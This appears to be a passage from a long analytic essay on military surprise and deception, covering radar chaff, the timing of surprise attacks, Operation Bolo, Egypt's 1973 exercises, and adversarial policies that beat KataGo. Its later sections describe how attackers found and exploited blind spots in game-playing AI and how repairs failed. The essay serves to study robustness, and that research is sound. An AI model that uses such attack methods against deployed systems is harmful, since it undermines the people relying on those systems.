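British scientists suggested using foil or wire against radar in 1937 and worked out a practical form, code-named Window, in early 1942. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*, the RAF then held Window back for more than a year because the commanders responsible for defending Britain feared that Germany would copy the strips and use them in raids on British cities. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, warned of a new Blitz.

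Germany had its own version, Düppel, and the same fear that the enemy would copy it. According to *Bundle of Window*, the RAF Museum's catalogue entry for some surviving strips, the Germans did not pursue the idea because using it would have given the RAF an effective tool. O'Dell writes that when Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, saw the results of experiments in 1942, he banned any more of them, including work on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain.

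Britain used the delay to modify its radars to limit the effect of foil and to bring newer sets with much shorter wavelengths into service. In May 1943 a German crew defected to Scotland in a night fighter, and an examination of its Lichtenstein radar confirmed that the strips would work. Churchill then approved their use from July. Göring's ban on studying foil protected a secret the British already knew. It also left German radars without protection against foil, which the British could not have known.

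The British fear that Germany would copy the strips was justified. German bombers dropped their own version, Düppel, on the night of 7–8 October 1943, about ten weeks after Hamburg, and used it again over London early in 1944. By then it helped them little, because they had few bombers and the RAF had many night fighters. It might have helped them much more in 1942, when the British radars had not yet been modified.

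### Radar and radio settings kept for war

The British used a reserve differently with Oboe, a radio system that guided bombers along a precise path to their target. In January 1944 the Germans shot down an aircraft that carried it, and within a week they were jamming the signal. The share of bombs that hit fell from 90% to less than 25%. The British had expected jamming and already had versions of Oboe on other wavelengths. They switched to these but kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, which fooled the Germans for more than six months.

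Armed forces now routinely prepare such alternatives, which US joint doctrine calls *wartime reserve modes*. These are characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, radios, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures. They make a force more effective if enemy commanders are unaware of them or misunderstand them beforehand, but an enemy who knew about them in advance could exploit or neutralise them. Forces save them for war or an emergency and rarely or never use them earlier. *JP 3-13.1*, a US electronic warfare manual since replaced by a newer one, became the doctrinal source for the term.

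The warning receiver on a military aircraft picks up radar pulses and compares their frequency, length and rhythm with a library of known signals. If they match those of a missile battery's tracking radar, the receiver warns the pilot and the aircraft can begin the jamming prepared for that radar. The library comes from years of listening to the other side's exercises and patrols, so it won't include a setting that a battery has never used within range of enemy receivers. When the battery first uses that setting, the receiver may report an unknown signal, match it to the wrong radar or discard it as noise. The library is the receiver's equivalent of training data, and the opponent can keep a signal out of it by not transmitting it.

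The traditional remedy is to record the new signal, send the recording to specialists, and distribute an updated library. *Adaptive* or *cognitive* electronic warfare is meant to shorten this to minutes or seconds by doing the work in flight. DARPA began a programme to achieve this, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, in 2012. In outline, such a system first groups pulses that share a direction and a rhythm, to separate one transmitter from the others. It then estimates what the transmitter is doing, without having to identify the radar model. A beam that sweeps past every few seconds is probably searching, and one that stays on the aircraft is probably tracking it. The system tries a form of jamming, checks whether the beam loses the aircraft, and adjusts.

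A radar's antenna and transmitter limit the frequencies and pulses it can produce, and it must keep illuminating an aircraft to track it, whatever mode it uses. A jamming system trained on how radars behave may therefore cope with a mode it has never encountered. But the system depends on feedback that the enemy controls. A radar operator who notices the jamming could pretend to lose the aircraft, so that the system settles on a technique that does not work. A reserve mode could also mimic a civilian weather radar, in which case the receiver might not examine the signal at all. These systems' performance against real enemy radars is mostly secret.

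### When to spend a surprise

Anyone holding a trick in reserve must decide when to use it. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats this as one problem shared by double agents, broken codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedure. Each use risks revealing the trick, which may then be unavailable on a more important day. Conditioning raises the same question, because breaking a habit has its full effect only once.

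Axelrod illustrated the problem with a game played with one die, in which waiting costs money and the player has to decide how high a throw justifies acting. Acting on any throw earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher earns the most, $8.25, while waiting for a six loses $3.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the idea to attacks on computer networks. Their model has four ingredients:

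- The *stakes*, $s$, are what the trick would gain if used now. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the probabilities of future ones.
- *Stealth*, $S$, is the chance that the trick will still work next period if the attacker uses it now.
- *Persistence*, $P$, is the chance that it will still work next period if the attacker does not use it.
- The *discount factor*, $w$, is the value today of a gain of 1 next period. At $w = 0.9$, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.

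The attacker chooses a threshold and uses the trick whenever the stakes reach it. Let $q$ be the chance that they do so in a given period, and $G$ the average gain when they do. The value of holding the trick, $V$, is then

$$V = q\,(G + wSV) + (1-q)\,wPV .$$

The first part covers periods in which the attacker uses the trick, collects $G$ and keeps it with probability $S$. The second covers periods in which the attacker waits and keeps it with probability $P$. Collecting the terms in $V$ gives the formula in the paper:

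$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P-S)} .$$

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, $w = 0.9$, and almost any use reveals the trick, so $S = 0.1$. For a threshold of 4, $q$ is one half and $G$ is 5, the average of 4, 5 and 6. If $P = 0.95$, the value is $2.5 / (0.145 + 0.3825)$, or 4.74. The table shows the value for every threshold at three levels of persistence. The middle column matches Axelrod and Iliev's results, and the other columns come from the same formula.

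| Use the trick on | $P = 0.95$ | $P = 0.8$ | $P = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any throw | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 or more | 4.26 | 4.14 | **3.92** |
| 3 or more | 4.58 | **4.29** | 3.80 |
| 4 or more | **4.74** | 4.20 | 3.42 |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 3.74 | 2.74 |
| 6 only | 3.67 | 2.60 | 1.64 |

The best policy is to wait for a 4 or more when $P$ is 0.95, a 3 or more when it is 0.8, and a 2 or more when it is 0.5. The reason is easier to see from a single decision. Using the trick now brings $s + wSV$, and waiting brings $wPV$, so the attacker should use it when

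$$s \ge w(P-S)V .$$

The right-hand side is the future value the attacker expects to lose by acting. It is about 3.6, 2.7 and 1.4 in the three cases, and the best threshold in each is the next whole number up.

The gains in this example differ little, but in international affairs a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy becomes to wait for a throw of 5 or more at the two higher levels of persistence, and 4 or more at the lowest. At the other extreme, thieves with stolen card numbers gain about the same on any day, so they do best to use a trick as soon and for as long as they can.

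Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders that a system's performance when the stakes are low is poor evidence of how it will perform when they are high, because an attacker may be saving its best tricks. For example, a target-recognition system might go through two years of border patrols without encountering any deception because the enemy hasn't yet had a good enough reason to use one.

### How far to trust the model

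Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and anyone might have found and fixed one of them, so its persistence was low. But it avoided detection for 17 months, so its stealth was high. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and the attackers apparently used Stuxnet as soon as they could. They also consider China's near-monopoly on rare-earth exports, which had high persistence because it could have lasted for years, but low stealth because using it was bound to alert the buyers. China cut off exports in 2010 during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain, and the importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something more important.

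These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what had happened when they estimated stealth, persistence and stakes. An academic writing on a University of Kent blog objected that the model asks users to guess probabilities and measure things nobody can measure. Some figures exist for software. Over three years, independent researchers rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular browsers, which suggests a persistence close to 1. A general deciding whether to reveal a new type of decoy has no comparable figures.

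In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the model treats each period's stakes as independent, like rolls of a die, although a tense month usually follows another tense month. They also object that it omits explicit losses after a trick is exposed, such as diplomatic damage. In their alternative model, if gains and losses follow a fixed trend, the best choice is to use the weapon at once or never. In their simulations with randomly varying gains, larger swings favoured earlier use. But they picked the best moment in each run after seeing the whole run, which no commander can do.

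The criticism about losses matters most for Window, because Britain was weighing the risk that Germany would use the strips when bombing British cities, and neither stealth nor persistence measures that risk. Better British radars reduced the expected loss without making the strips any more effective over Germany. In a model that included retaliation, this change alone could be enough to favour using the strips over waiting.

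### What faster updating changes

In the model, an enemy that adapts quickly can make a trick more or less worth saving, depending on when it adapts. If the target only reacts faster *after* an attack, stealth falls and the attacker should be more patient, because each use is now more likely to ruin the trick for later. With $P$ fixed at 0.8, Axelrod and Iliev's figures show the best threshold rising from 1 to 3 as $S$ falls from 0.8 to 0.1. If the target improves its system regularly whether or not anyone has attacked it, persistence falls and the attacker should act sooner. Retraining on new images every month, fitting new sensors, and testing the system against its owner's own decoys can all lower persistence.

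Stealth and persistence usually fall together. Axelrod and Iliev also calculated the best threshold when stealth is always half of persistence. It drops from 4 when $P$ is 1 to 3 when $P$ is 0.8, and at 0.4 the attacker should use the trick on any throw. The fall in persistence therefore affects the threshold more than the fall in stealth. The same holds for tricks that the target is almost certain to notice the first time, as the Germans noticed the foil. The stealth of such tricks is already near zero, so faster updating mostly shortens the time they would stay usable if held in reserve.

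The faster the target updates, therefore, the more reason there generally is to use a surprise early, for less important gains. Axelrod noted a related pressure in peacetime. If a secret becomes more likely to leak or go out of date each year, and important events are years apart, its owner may do better to use it now, for instance to influence what the other side buys and where it deploys its forces. An army that expects its rival to retrain its AI every month has a similar reason not to wait for a war, and in a crisis it may feel it has to act before the next update.

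## Building up an expectation and breaking it: Vietnam 1967 and Suez 1973

Radar operators had never met the foil dropped over Hamburg in action, but in January 1967 North Vietnamese air controllers saw what looked like an ordinary American bombing raid, and in October 1973 Israeli intelligence officers saw what looked like an ordinary Egyptian exercise. Both had learned a true pattern from long observation, and both suffered badly when it stopped holding. American bomber crews had fallen into their habits without meaning to deceive anyone, and fighter pilots then copied those habits, whereas Egypt held its exercises partly so that Israel would get used to them.

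### Fighters disguised as bombers

In late 1966, the F-105 Thunderchiefs that flew many of the American bombing raids on North Vietnam began to carry a jamming pod called the QRC-160. The pod jammed the radars that aimed missiles and guns so well that the North Vietnamese turned to their fighters instead, above all the MiG-21. The US thought they had only 16 of these. Ground controllers guided each MiG to a position behind the bombers, where the pilot fired a missile and left. Even if the missile missed, the attack succeeded as long as the bombers dropped their bombs early to escape. According to Antuña's *Operation BOLO Research Paper*, 20% of strike sorties were forced to do this.

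The controllers had good reason to avoid the F-4 Phantom, which was built to fight other aircraft. They couldn't tell from a radar echo whether an aircraft was carrying bombs, so they relied on signs that usually went along with bombs. Antuña lists the pod's emissions, the pilots' radio calls and the call signs of the F-105 units. Only the F-105s carried the pod, which protected them from missiles but also identified them to the controllers. The Americans also kept flying the same routes at the same speeds and in the same formations, partly because their own rules left them few ways to approach a target.

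Colonel Robin Olds, who commanded a wing of F-4s in Thailand, was not allowed to attack the MiGs' airfields, so he had to lure the MiGs into the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MiG Sweep* (1998) describes how his F-4s imitated an F-105 bombing raid. They flew the F-105s' route at 480 knots, accelerated to 540 at the Red River, and spread out into the formation F-105s used when jamming. They carried borrowed jamming pods, whose shells ground crews had to reinforce to fit the F-4. The pilots also imitated the radio chatter of a bombing mission.

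Accounts differ on the call signs. Kunsan Air Base's *OPERATION BOLO* and the US Air Force's Air Education and Training Command say the F-4s used the F-105s' call signs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the planners named the flights after cars, such as Ford and Rambler, which dismayed Olds, who had wanted names like the bombers'. If the magazine is right, the imitation was imperfect but still worked because the other cues matched.

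On 2 January 1967 Olds arrived over the MiG base at Phuc Yen and found nothing in the air, because the controllers had delayed the MiGs' take-off by about 15 minutes due to thick cloud. The MiGs then came up through the cloud, and in 13 minutes twelve F-4s fought fourteen of them and shot down seven without loss, by the American count. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *OPERATION BOLO* puts those seven at about half the operational force.

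The plan for the operation included 96 fighters, supported by tankers, radar aircraft and rescue crews. Olds went ahead in bad weather because he had the pods on loan for only seven days. A smaller variation followed almost at once, with two F-4s flying so close together that they would appear on radar as a single reconnaissance aircraft. They got no reaction on 5 January, but on 6 January four MiGs attacked them and the F-4s shot down two. The controllers had just learned that what looked like a bomber formation might be fighters, but they apparently did not apply the lesson to what looked like a lone aircraft.

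The MiG-21s then stood down for three months, although the controllers must have noticed the trick within minutes. They still had no better way of identifying a bomber, and they could no longer trust the old signs, even when a raid was real. If, to take an invented figure, an ambush does the defenders seven times as much harm as a successful interception does them good, they should send up fighters only when the chance of an ambush is below one in eight. Because the defenders had so few aircraft left, the possibility of another Bolo gave the bombers some protection.

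### Exercises on the canal

Since the 1967 war, Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula up to the Suez Canal. Most of its soldiers were reservists, and it planned on having 24 to 48 hours' warning to call them up. Egypt could not hide its preparations for sending five divisions across the canal, so it had to make them look like something else.

The Egyptian army had held large manoeuvres every spring and autumn since 1968. The autumn 1973 exercise, Tahrir 41, was scheduled for 1 to 7 October and included a practice canal crossing. Israel knew the scenario and saw nothing new in it. Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October, which made the mobilisation look routine. Weeks earlier, convoys had carried bridging equipment to the canal and left some of it hidden there when they drove away. On the morning of the attack, Egyptian soldiers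 were still swimming and fishing in view of Israeli lookouts. Most Egyptian officers also thought they were on an exercise. Division commanders learned the date of the war only on 3 October, and battalion commanders on 5 October.

In April and May that year, Israel had already reacted to reports that Egypt was about to attack and to a build-up of troops, guns and bridges at the canal. The army went on alert, began to mobilise reservists, set up a new armoured division and moved supply depots nearer the front. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said throughout that war was very unlikely. When no war came, the army had spent money on an apparently needless alert, and Zeira's standing rose.

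His confidence rested on what Israelis later called "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, especially air bases, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt to have the necessary weapons before 1975 or 1976. The reasoning was sound for a war to retake all of Sinai, but in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided to seize only a strip 8 to 12 km wide along the canal, where missile batteries on the Egyptian side could protect his troops from Israeli aircraft.

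Sadat's unfulfilled threats made warnings less credible. He had called 1971 "the Year of Decision" but let the year pass without acting, then made more threats in 1972. By then Israeli intelligence saw his threats as "a case of crying wolf", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*.

By early October the signs were much stronger than in the spring. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks near the front line, up from 250 six months before, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. Aryeh Shalev, a senior intelligence officer, told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and reminded her that his directorate had been right in May. The directorate changed its assessment only early on 6 October, about ten hours before the attack, and most reserve units mobilised after the fighting had begun. The surprise was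 over within a day, but Egypt used it to establish itself across the canal, repel a major counterattack on 8 October and keep troops on the eastern bank until the war ended.

### Why experience made the forecast worse

Consider an analyst who starts with no opinion and estimates the chance of an attack only from how earlier build-ups ended. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that the next one is an attack, after $n$ that were not, as

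$$p = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The estimate starts at 50% and falls to 14% after five quiet exercises and 8% after ten, which is roughly how many exercises Egypt had held since 1968. Suppose also that being caught unprepared would be ten times as bad as mobilising. Mobilisation is then worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds 10%, so the analyst recommends it at first and stops after the eighth quiet exercise. A newcomer who knew nothing of the earlier exercises would still estimate 50% and recommend mobilising.

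The formula assumes that each build-up has the same unknown chance of being an attack. But Egypt could choose when to attack, and had good reason to wait until Israel had stopped reacting. Egypt might have been only training, or it might have been training until Israel relaxed and planning to attack then. Under both explanations, all the early exercises end quietly, so even ten quiet exercises are no evidence for one over the other, though they feel like strong evidence.

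Egypt used conditioning, whereas Bolo relied on mimicry. The North Vietnamese controllers learned something true about F-105s from every F-105 raid they tracked, and it remained true after Bolo. They lost because other aircraft imitated F-105s. In Egypt's case, the same army carried out the earlier manoeuvres and decided when they would stop being a guide to its behaviour. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, says one aim of the manoeuvres was to make Israel go on alert periodically until it grew accustomed to them.

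The exercises were not data poisoning, because Egypt did not tamper with Israel's records of them. Each was correctly labeled an exercise, so deleting suspicious records, a common remedy for poisoning, would not have helped. A program retrained after every exercise would have had the same trouble as the analyst.

Egypt also supplied false data. Its deception team planted stories in the Arab and foreign press about badly maintained equipment and quarrels with Syria, knowing that Israel collected such reports. These stories come much closer to data poisoning. Egypt could check the results, since Israeli newspapers repeated the stories and Israeli leaders said publicly that they did not expect war.

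### Certain and wrong

Sadat had ordered a study of what Israel believed about its own security, based largely on Israeli leaders' press interviews. The planted stories then confirmed those beliefs. American military writers call this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general: it is easier to strengthen an enemy's existing belief than to replace it. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, for example, the Allies invented an army in south-east England to support the German expectation that the main invasion would come at the Pas de Calais.

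Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, two American researchers on deception, distinguished confusing deceptions, which make the enemy hesitate between several possibilities, from misleading ones, which reduce uncertainty and leave the enemy, in a phrase quoted by War on the Rocks, "very certain and very wrong". Bolo and the Egyptian plan were both misleading. Window was closer to the confusing type, since the operators at Hamburg soon knew that most of their echoes were false but could not tell which. Confusion tends to lower the confidence that an automated system reports, and a designer can have uncertain cases sent to a person. A misleading deception may leave the reported confidence high, so the case is not sent for review.

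Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, made the best-known attempt to count how often deception works. He collected cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968, and tabulated 67 of them:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Surprise and deception | 49 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 |

Deception thus accompanied 82% of the surprises, and seven in eight deceptions achieved surprise. These figures do not show how much deception raises the chance of surprise, because that also depends on how many operations involved neither deception nor surprise. Attackers who did not deceive would have achieved surprise half the time if there were 11 such operations, but only 10% of the time if there were 99. Whaley gathered some of these operations for comparison but warned that they were "grossly under-represented".

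Whaley's search method may also have inflated his result. About halfway through the work, he decided to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. Failed deceptions would not have received the same scrutiny. He found that the enemy suffered 6.3 casualties for each of the attacker's when surprise involved deception, compared with 2.0 for surprise alone, but he also treated lopsided casualties as a clue that deception had occurred. Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* examined a random sample of 40 battles and found deception in 30–53% of operations, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80%. This suggests that deception is less common than lists of famous examples imply, although the figure is not directly comparable with Whaley's 82%, which covers only surprises.

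Whaley's figures on false alarms are more relevant to 1973. In his wider collection, which includes smaller battles and some operations without surprise, false alerts preceded 20 operations. Of these, 17 (85%) surprised the victim, compared with 59% of operations without a false alert. Twenty cases are few, and the selection problems remain, but the Suez crossing fits the pattern and happened four years after he published. In at least five of the 17, some of the warnings had been correct and the attacker had postponed. About 44% of all the operations he checked began late. An alarm that comes to nothing is therefore weak evidence that the source was wrong, although the people who acted on it seldom see it that way.

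### How much did the exercises explain?

Historians disagree about whether Egypt deceived Israel or Israel deceived itself. Israeli intelligence had considered war unlikely since at least the ceasefire of August 1970, according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*. Segal, Ahn and Jalota argue in a 2012 student paper, *The Yom Kippur War*, that American and Israeli leaders had ruled out total war and so missed the signs of a limited one. On this view, Israeli intelligence would have made the same forecast from the Concept even if Egypt had never held an exercise.

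The Syrian front supports that view. Tahrir 41 did not explain the 850 Syrian tanks, yet Israeli intelligence dismissed them as a defensive measure or preparation for a raid, largely because it believed that Syria would not fight without Egypt. It also had another innocent explanation in the air battle of 13 September, when Israel shot down twelve Syrian aircraft. The exercises did not fool everyone, either. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria in the intelligence directorate's research division thought war was certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who relied on the directorate did not know this.

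But the Concept cannot explain why Israel behaved differently in spring and autumn. Zeira held to it both times, yet the army began to mobilise in May and waited in early October, when the evidence of an attack was stronger. By then the spring alert had proved false, and Shalev cited it to the prime minister. This is good evidence that the false alarm mattered, and Israel would have drawn the same lesson from it whether Sadat staged the May crisis or meant to attack and put it off. Nobody has established which he did, so the episode is weaker evidence of Egyptian skill.

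The exercises were probably the main reason Israel discounted what it saw at the canal itself. Bridging equipment and five divisions at the water's edge would have been hard to reconcile with the Concept if there had been no exercise to account for them. But the exercises rehearsed a canal crossing, which might have looked alarming too if Israel had not already believed the Concept.

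## Unfamiliar play against superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, has played more than 100 million training games against itself since 2020, according to its training website. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that plays like a beginner and beat KataGo in 97% of games by steering the game into positions that KataGo's training had rarely included.

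### How KataGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is safe, because the opponent can never fill both.

Given a board position, KataGo's neural network estimates the chance of winning and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A search procedure uses the network to try out sequences of moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before it moves. With about a hundred visits, it is stronger than the best human players.

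KataGo trains by playing both sides of each game. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network plays the next batch of games. KataGo's training distribution is therefore the positions that arise when it plays itself, a tiny part of the roughly $10^{172}$ positions possible in Go.

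In self-play, both sides share the same blind spots, so a program can remain exploitable even though an idealised form of self-play leads in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If the network wrongly rates some kind of group as safe, neither side tries to capture it, so the program doesn't lose the games that would correct the error. KataGo badly misjudges large groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are normally very rare.

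### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained a new network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights. When the attacking program looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The attacker started from random play and would have lost almost every game, so the team first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it to stronger versions as its win rate rose, and then let KataGo search more before each move.

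A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first successful attack exploited this rule by inducing KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they obtained a different attack that doesn't depend on passing.

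This second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on an expensive home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 2,223 days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it. The team also put it on a public server for a month, where it earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games, so most amateurs can beat it.

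Game theorists measure such weaknesses by *exploitability*, the gap between what a strategy would earn under perfect play and what it earns against its worst possible opponent. A perfect player who takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games against anyone. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the share of games that strategy $\pi$ wins against $\sigma$, then

$$e(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma).$$

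KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the attacker, so its exploitability is at least 0.473 out of a maximum of 0.5. Its near-perfect record against human players did not reveal this, because none of them was the opponent it does worst against.

### The loop that KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game move by move:

1. By the tenth move, the attacker has played so badly that KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
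2. On move 20, the attacker begins a small cluster of stones that looks certain to die. KataGo's stones gradually close around it.
3. From move 74, the attacker places stones around the outside of KataGo's. Over more than a hundred moves KataGo's stones become a closed loop, with enemy stones both inside and outside.
4. The loop is now in danger. KataGo could still save it with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere.
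5. On move 189, the attacker completes the trap. KataGo can no longer save the loop, and its loss decides the game.

In most such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. Like the pilot agent in Scenario Zero, KataGo continues as if conditions were normal.

The loop itself seems to cause the error. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone. This broke the loop but changed the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

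More search helps, but not reliably. The team tested ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. They then tested five harder positions, from games it had lost at one million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits.

### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even these low win rates are notable because the best human players almost never beat either program.

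Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, did much better with the same idea. He studied the attacker's games and used the method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the method against several programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

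A comment under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the research, explains why the attacking program transferred so poorly to Go programs other than KataGo. All the neural-network Go programs badly misjudge the same final positions, but they reach them through different moves. The attacker had memorised sequences that lead KataGo to those positions, while a person who understands the goal can adjust when an opponent replies differently.

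### Attempts at repair

The researchers told KataGo's developer, David Wu, about the weakness and gave him their game records. From mid-December 2022, KataGo began 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The attacker's results declined steadily, and against a network released in May 2023 it won none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, using about half as much computing as before. Using a slightly different loop, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

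*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three kinds of repair. One was KataGo's own training against such attacks, which by then used more hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues beat KataGo's December 2023 network with a new loop and with a "gift" attack that involves no loop. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones, and the rule against repeating a board position then stops KataGo from capturing one back. Wu added both attacks to the training in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues beat the May 2024 network with a larger loop.

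The researchers also trained KataGo against the original attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. But the ninth attacker could still beat the final version, and so could a separately trained attacker that had never played the versions in between.

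The third repair replaced the network's design. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might stop it from evaluating large loops. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original attacker, without retraining, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won far more often.

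| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth attacker's loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate attacker's loop | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate attacker's loop | 4,096 | 4% |
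| Vision transformer | Retrained attacker's loop | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, who often needed only a small fraction of the computing used to build the program they beat. The separate attacker in the table used less than 5%. The defender does better if only the computing for repairs is counted, since over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But each repair covers only the loops it trained on. Loops vary in size, in what lies inside them and in how the surrounding stones are arranged, and KataGo does not generalise well from one variety to the next, whereas human players find them all about equally easy to handle.

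Because the vision transformer was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. But in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in two networks trained on a million games between strong human players. In tests based on 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a convolutional network and 24% of the time against a hybrid that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Neither network learned from self-play, so self-play cannot be the only cause. Human players also rarely form these loops, which suggests that the shortage of examples matters more than who played the games.

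### KataGo in 2026

KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and its website describes them as stronger and more efficient than earlier models. Nobody seems to have published a test of the cyclic attack on them. The hybrid network's results suggest that the new design may help, but Ju and colleagues did not report training a new attacker against it. New attackers defeated every repair Tseng and colleagues tried. The original attack stopped working within about five months of the first repair, but new versions still worked in May 2024. A determined attacker could probably find another today, perhaps with more effort.

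People can also beat KataGo without the trick if they get a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. He began each game with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026) credits his second-game win to a well-chosen opening and precise endgame play. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's earlier wins. The trick was worth more than Shin's two-stone advantage, since Pelrine could use it to win even after giving KataGo nine stones.

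### A computed weakness that people can use

Wang and colleagues found the weakness by running an optimisation against a particular model, much as an attacker finds a crafted perturbation. The resulting attack was partly specific to that model. An attacker trained against the latest network did poorly against a much earlier one, and each repair meant the attacker had to be optimised again, as Gilmer and colleagues would have predicted.

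The attack, however, consists of legal moves that lead to an unusual position where KataGo really is in danger, rather than a small change that disguises a position but leaves the right answer the same. It is therefore a deliberate shift, specifically one that relies on novelty. Once Pelrine understood the attack, he no longer needed the model or a computer. The optimisation mattered for discovering the weakness, which apparently nobody had exploited in more than three years of public use.

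In other games, people found weaknesses by experimenting. OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the battle game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it, and one reportedly won ten games in a row. In 2017, visitors to a tournament beat OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program by luring its computer-controlled troops into a chase around the map, a tactic the program had not learned to handle.

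DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the war game StarCraft II, won five games against the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then lost a live rematch in January 2019. Komincz repeatedly flew two units into its base and withdrew them. Each time, AlphaStar turned its army back to defend, which gave him time to build a stronger one. This was only one game, and the version he beat was newly trained and had a more restricted view of the map, so it may have been weaker regardless of his tactic. Later that year AlphaStar played anonymously on the public server, so opponents could not easily practise against it. DeepMind had also trained it against "exploiter" programs rewarded for beating it, a defensive use of a method similar to Wang and colleagues' attack.

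### What an enemy army would lack

KataGo's attackers could practise as much as they liked on an exact copy that never changed. An army might get a copy by capturing equipment, as Britain did when the German night fighter landed in Scotland in 1943, or by buying the same commercial product. It could also practise on an open-source system and hope that the real target shares its weaknesses, as the Go programs did. Otherwise it has to probe the live system, as day traders did with a market maker's algorithm. A copy goes out of date when the owner retrains the original, though KataGo's trouble with loops survived many updates.

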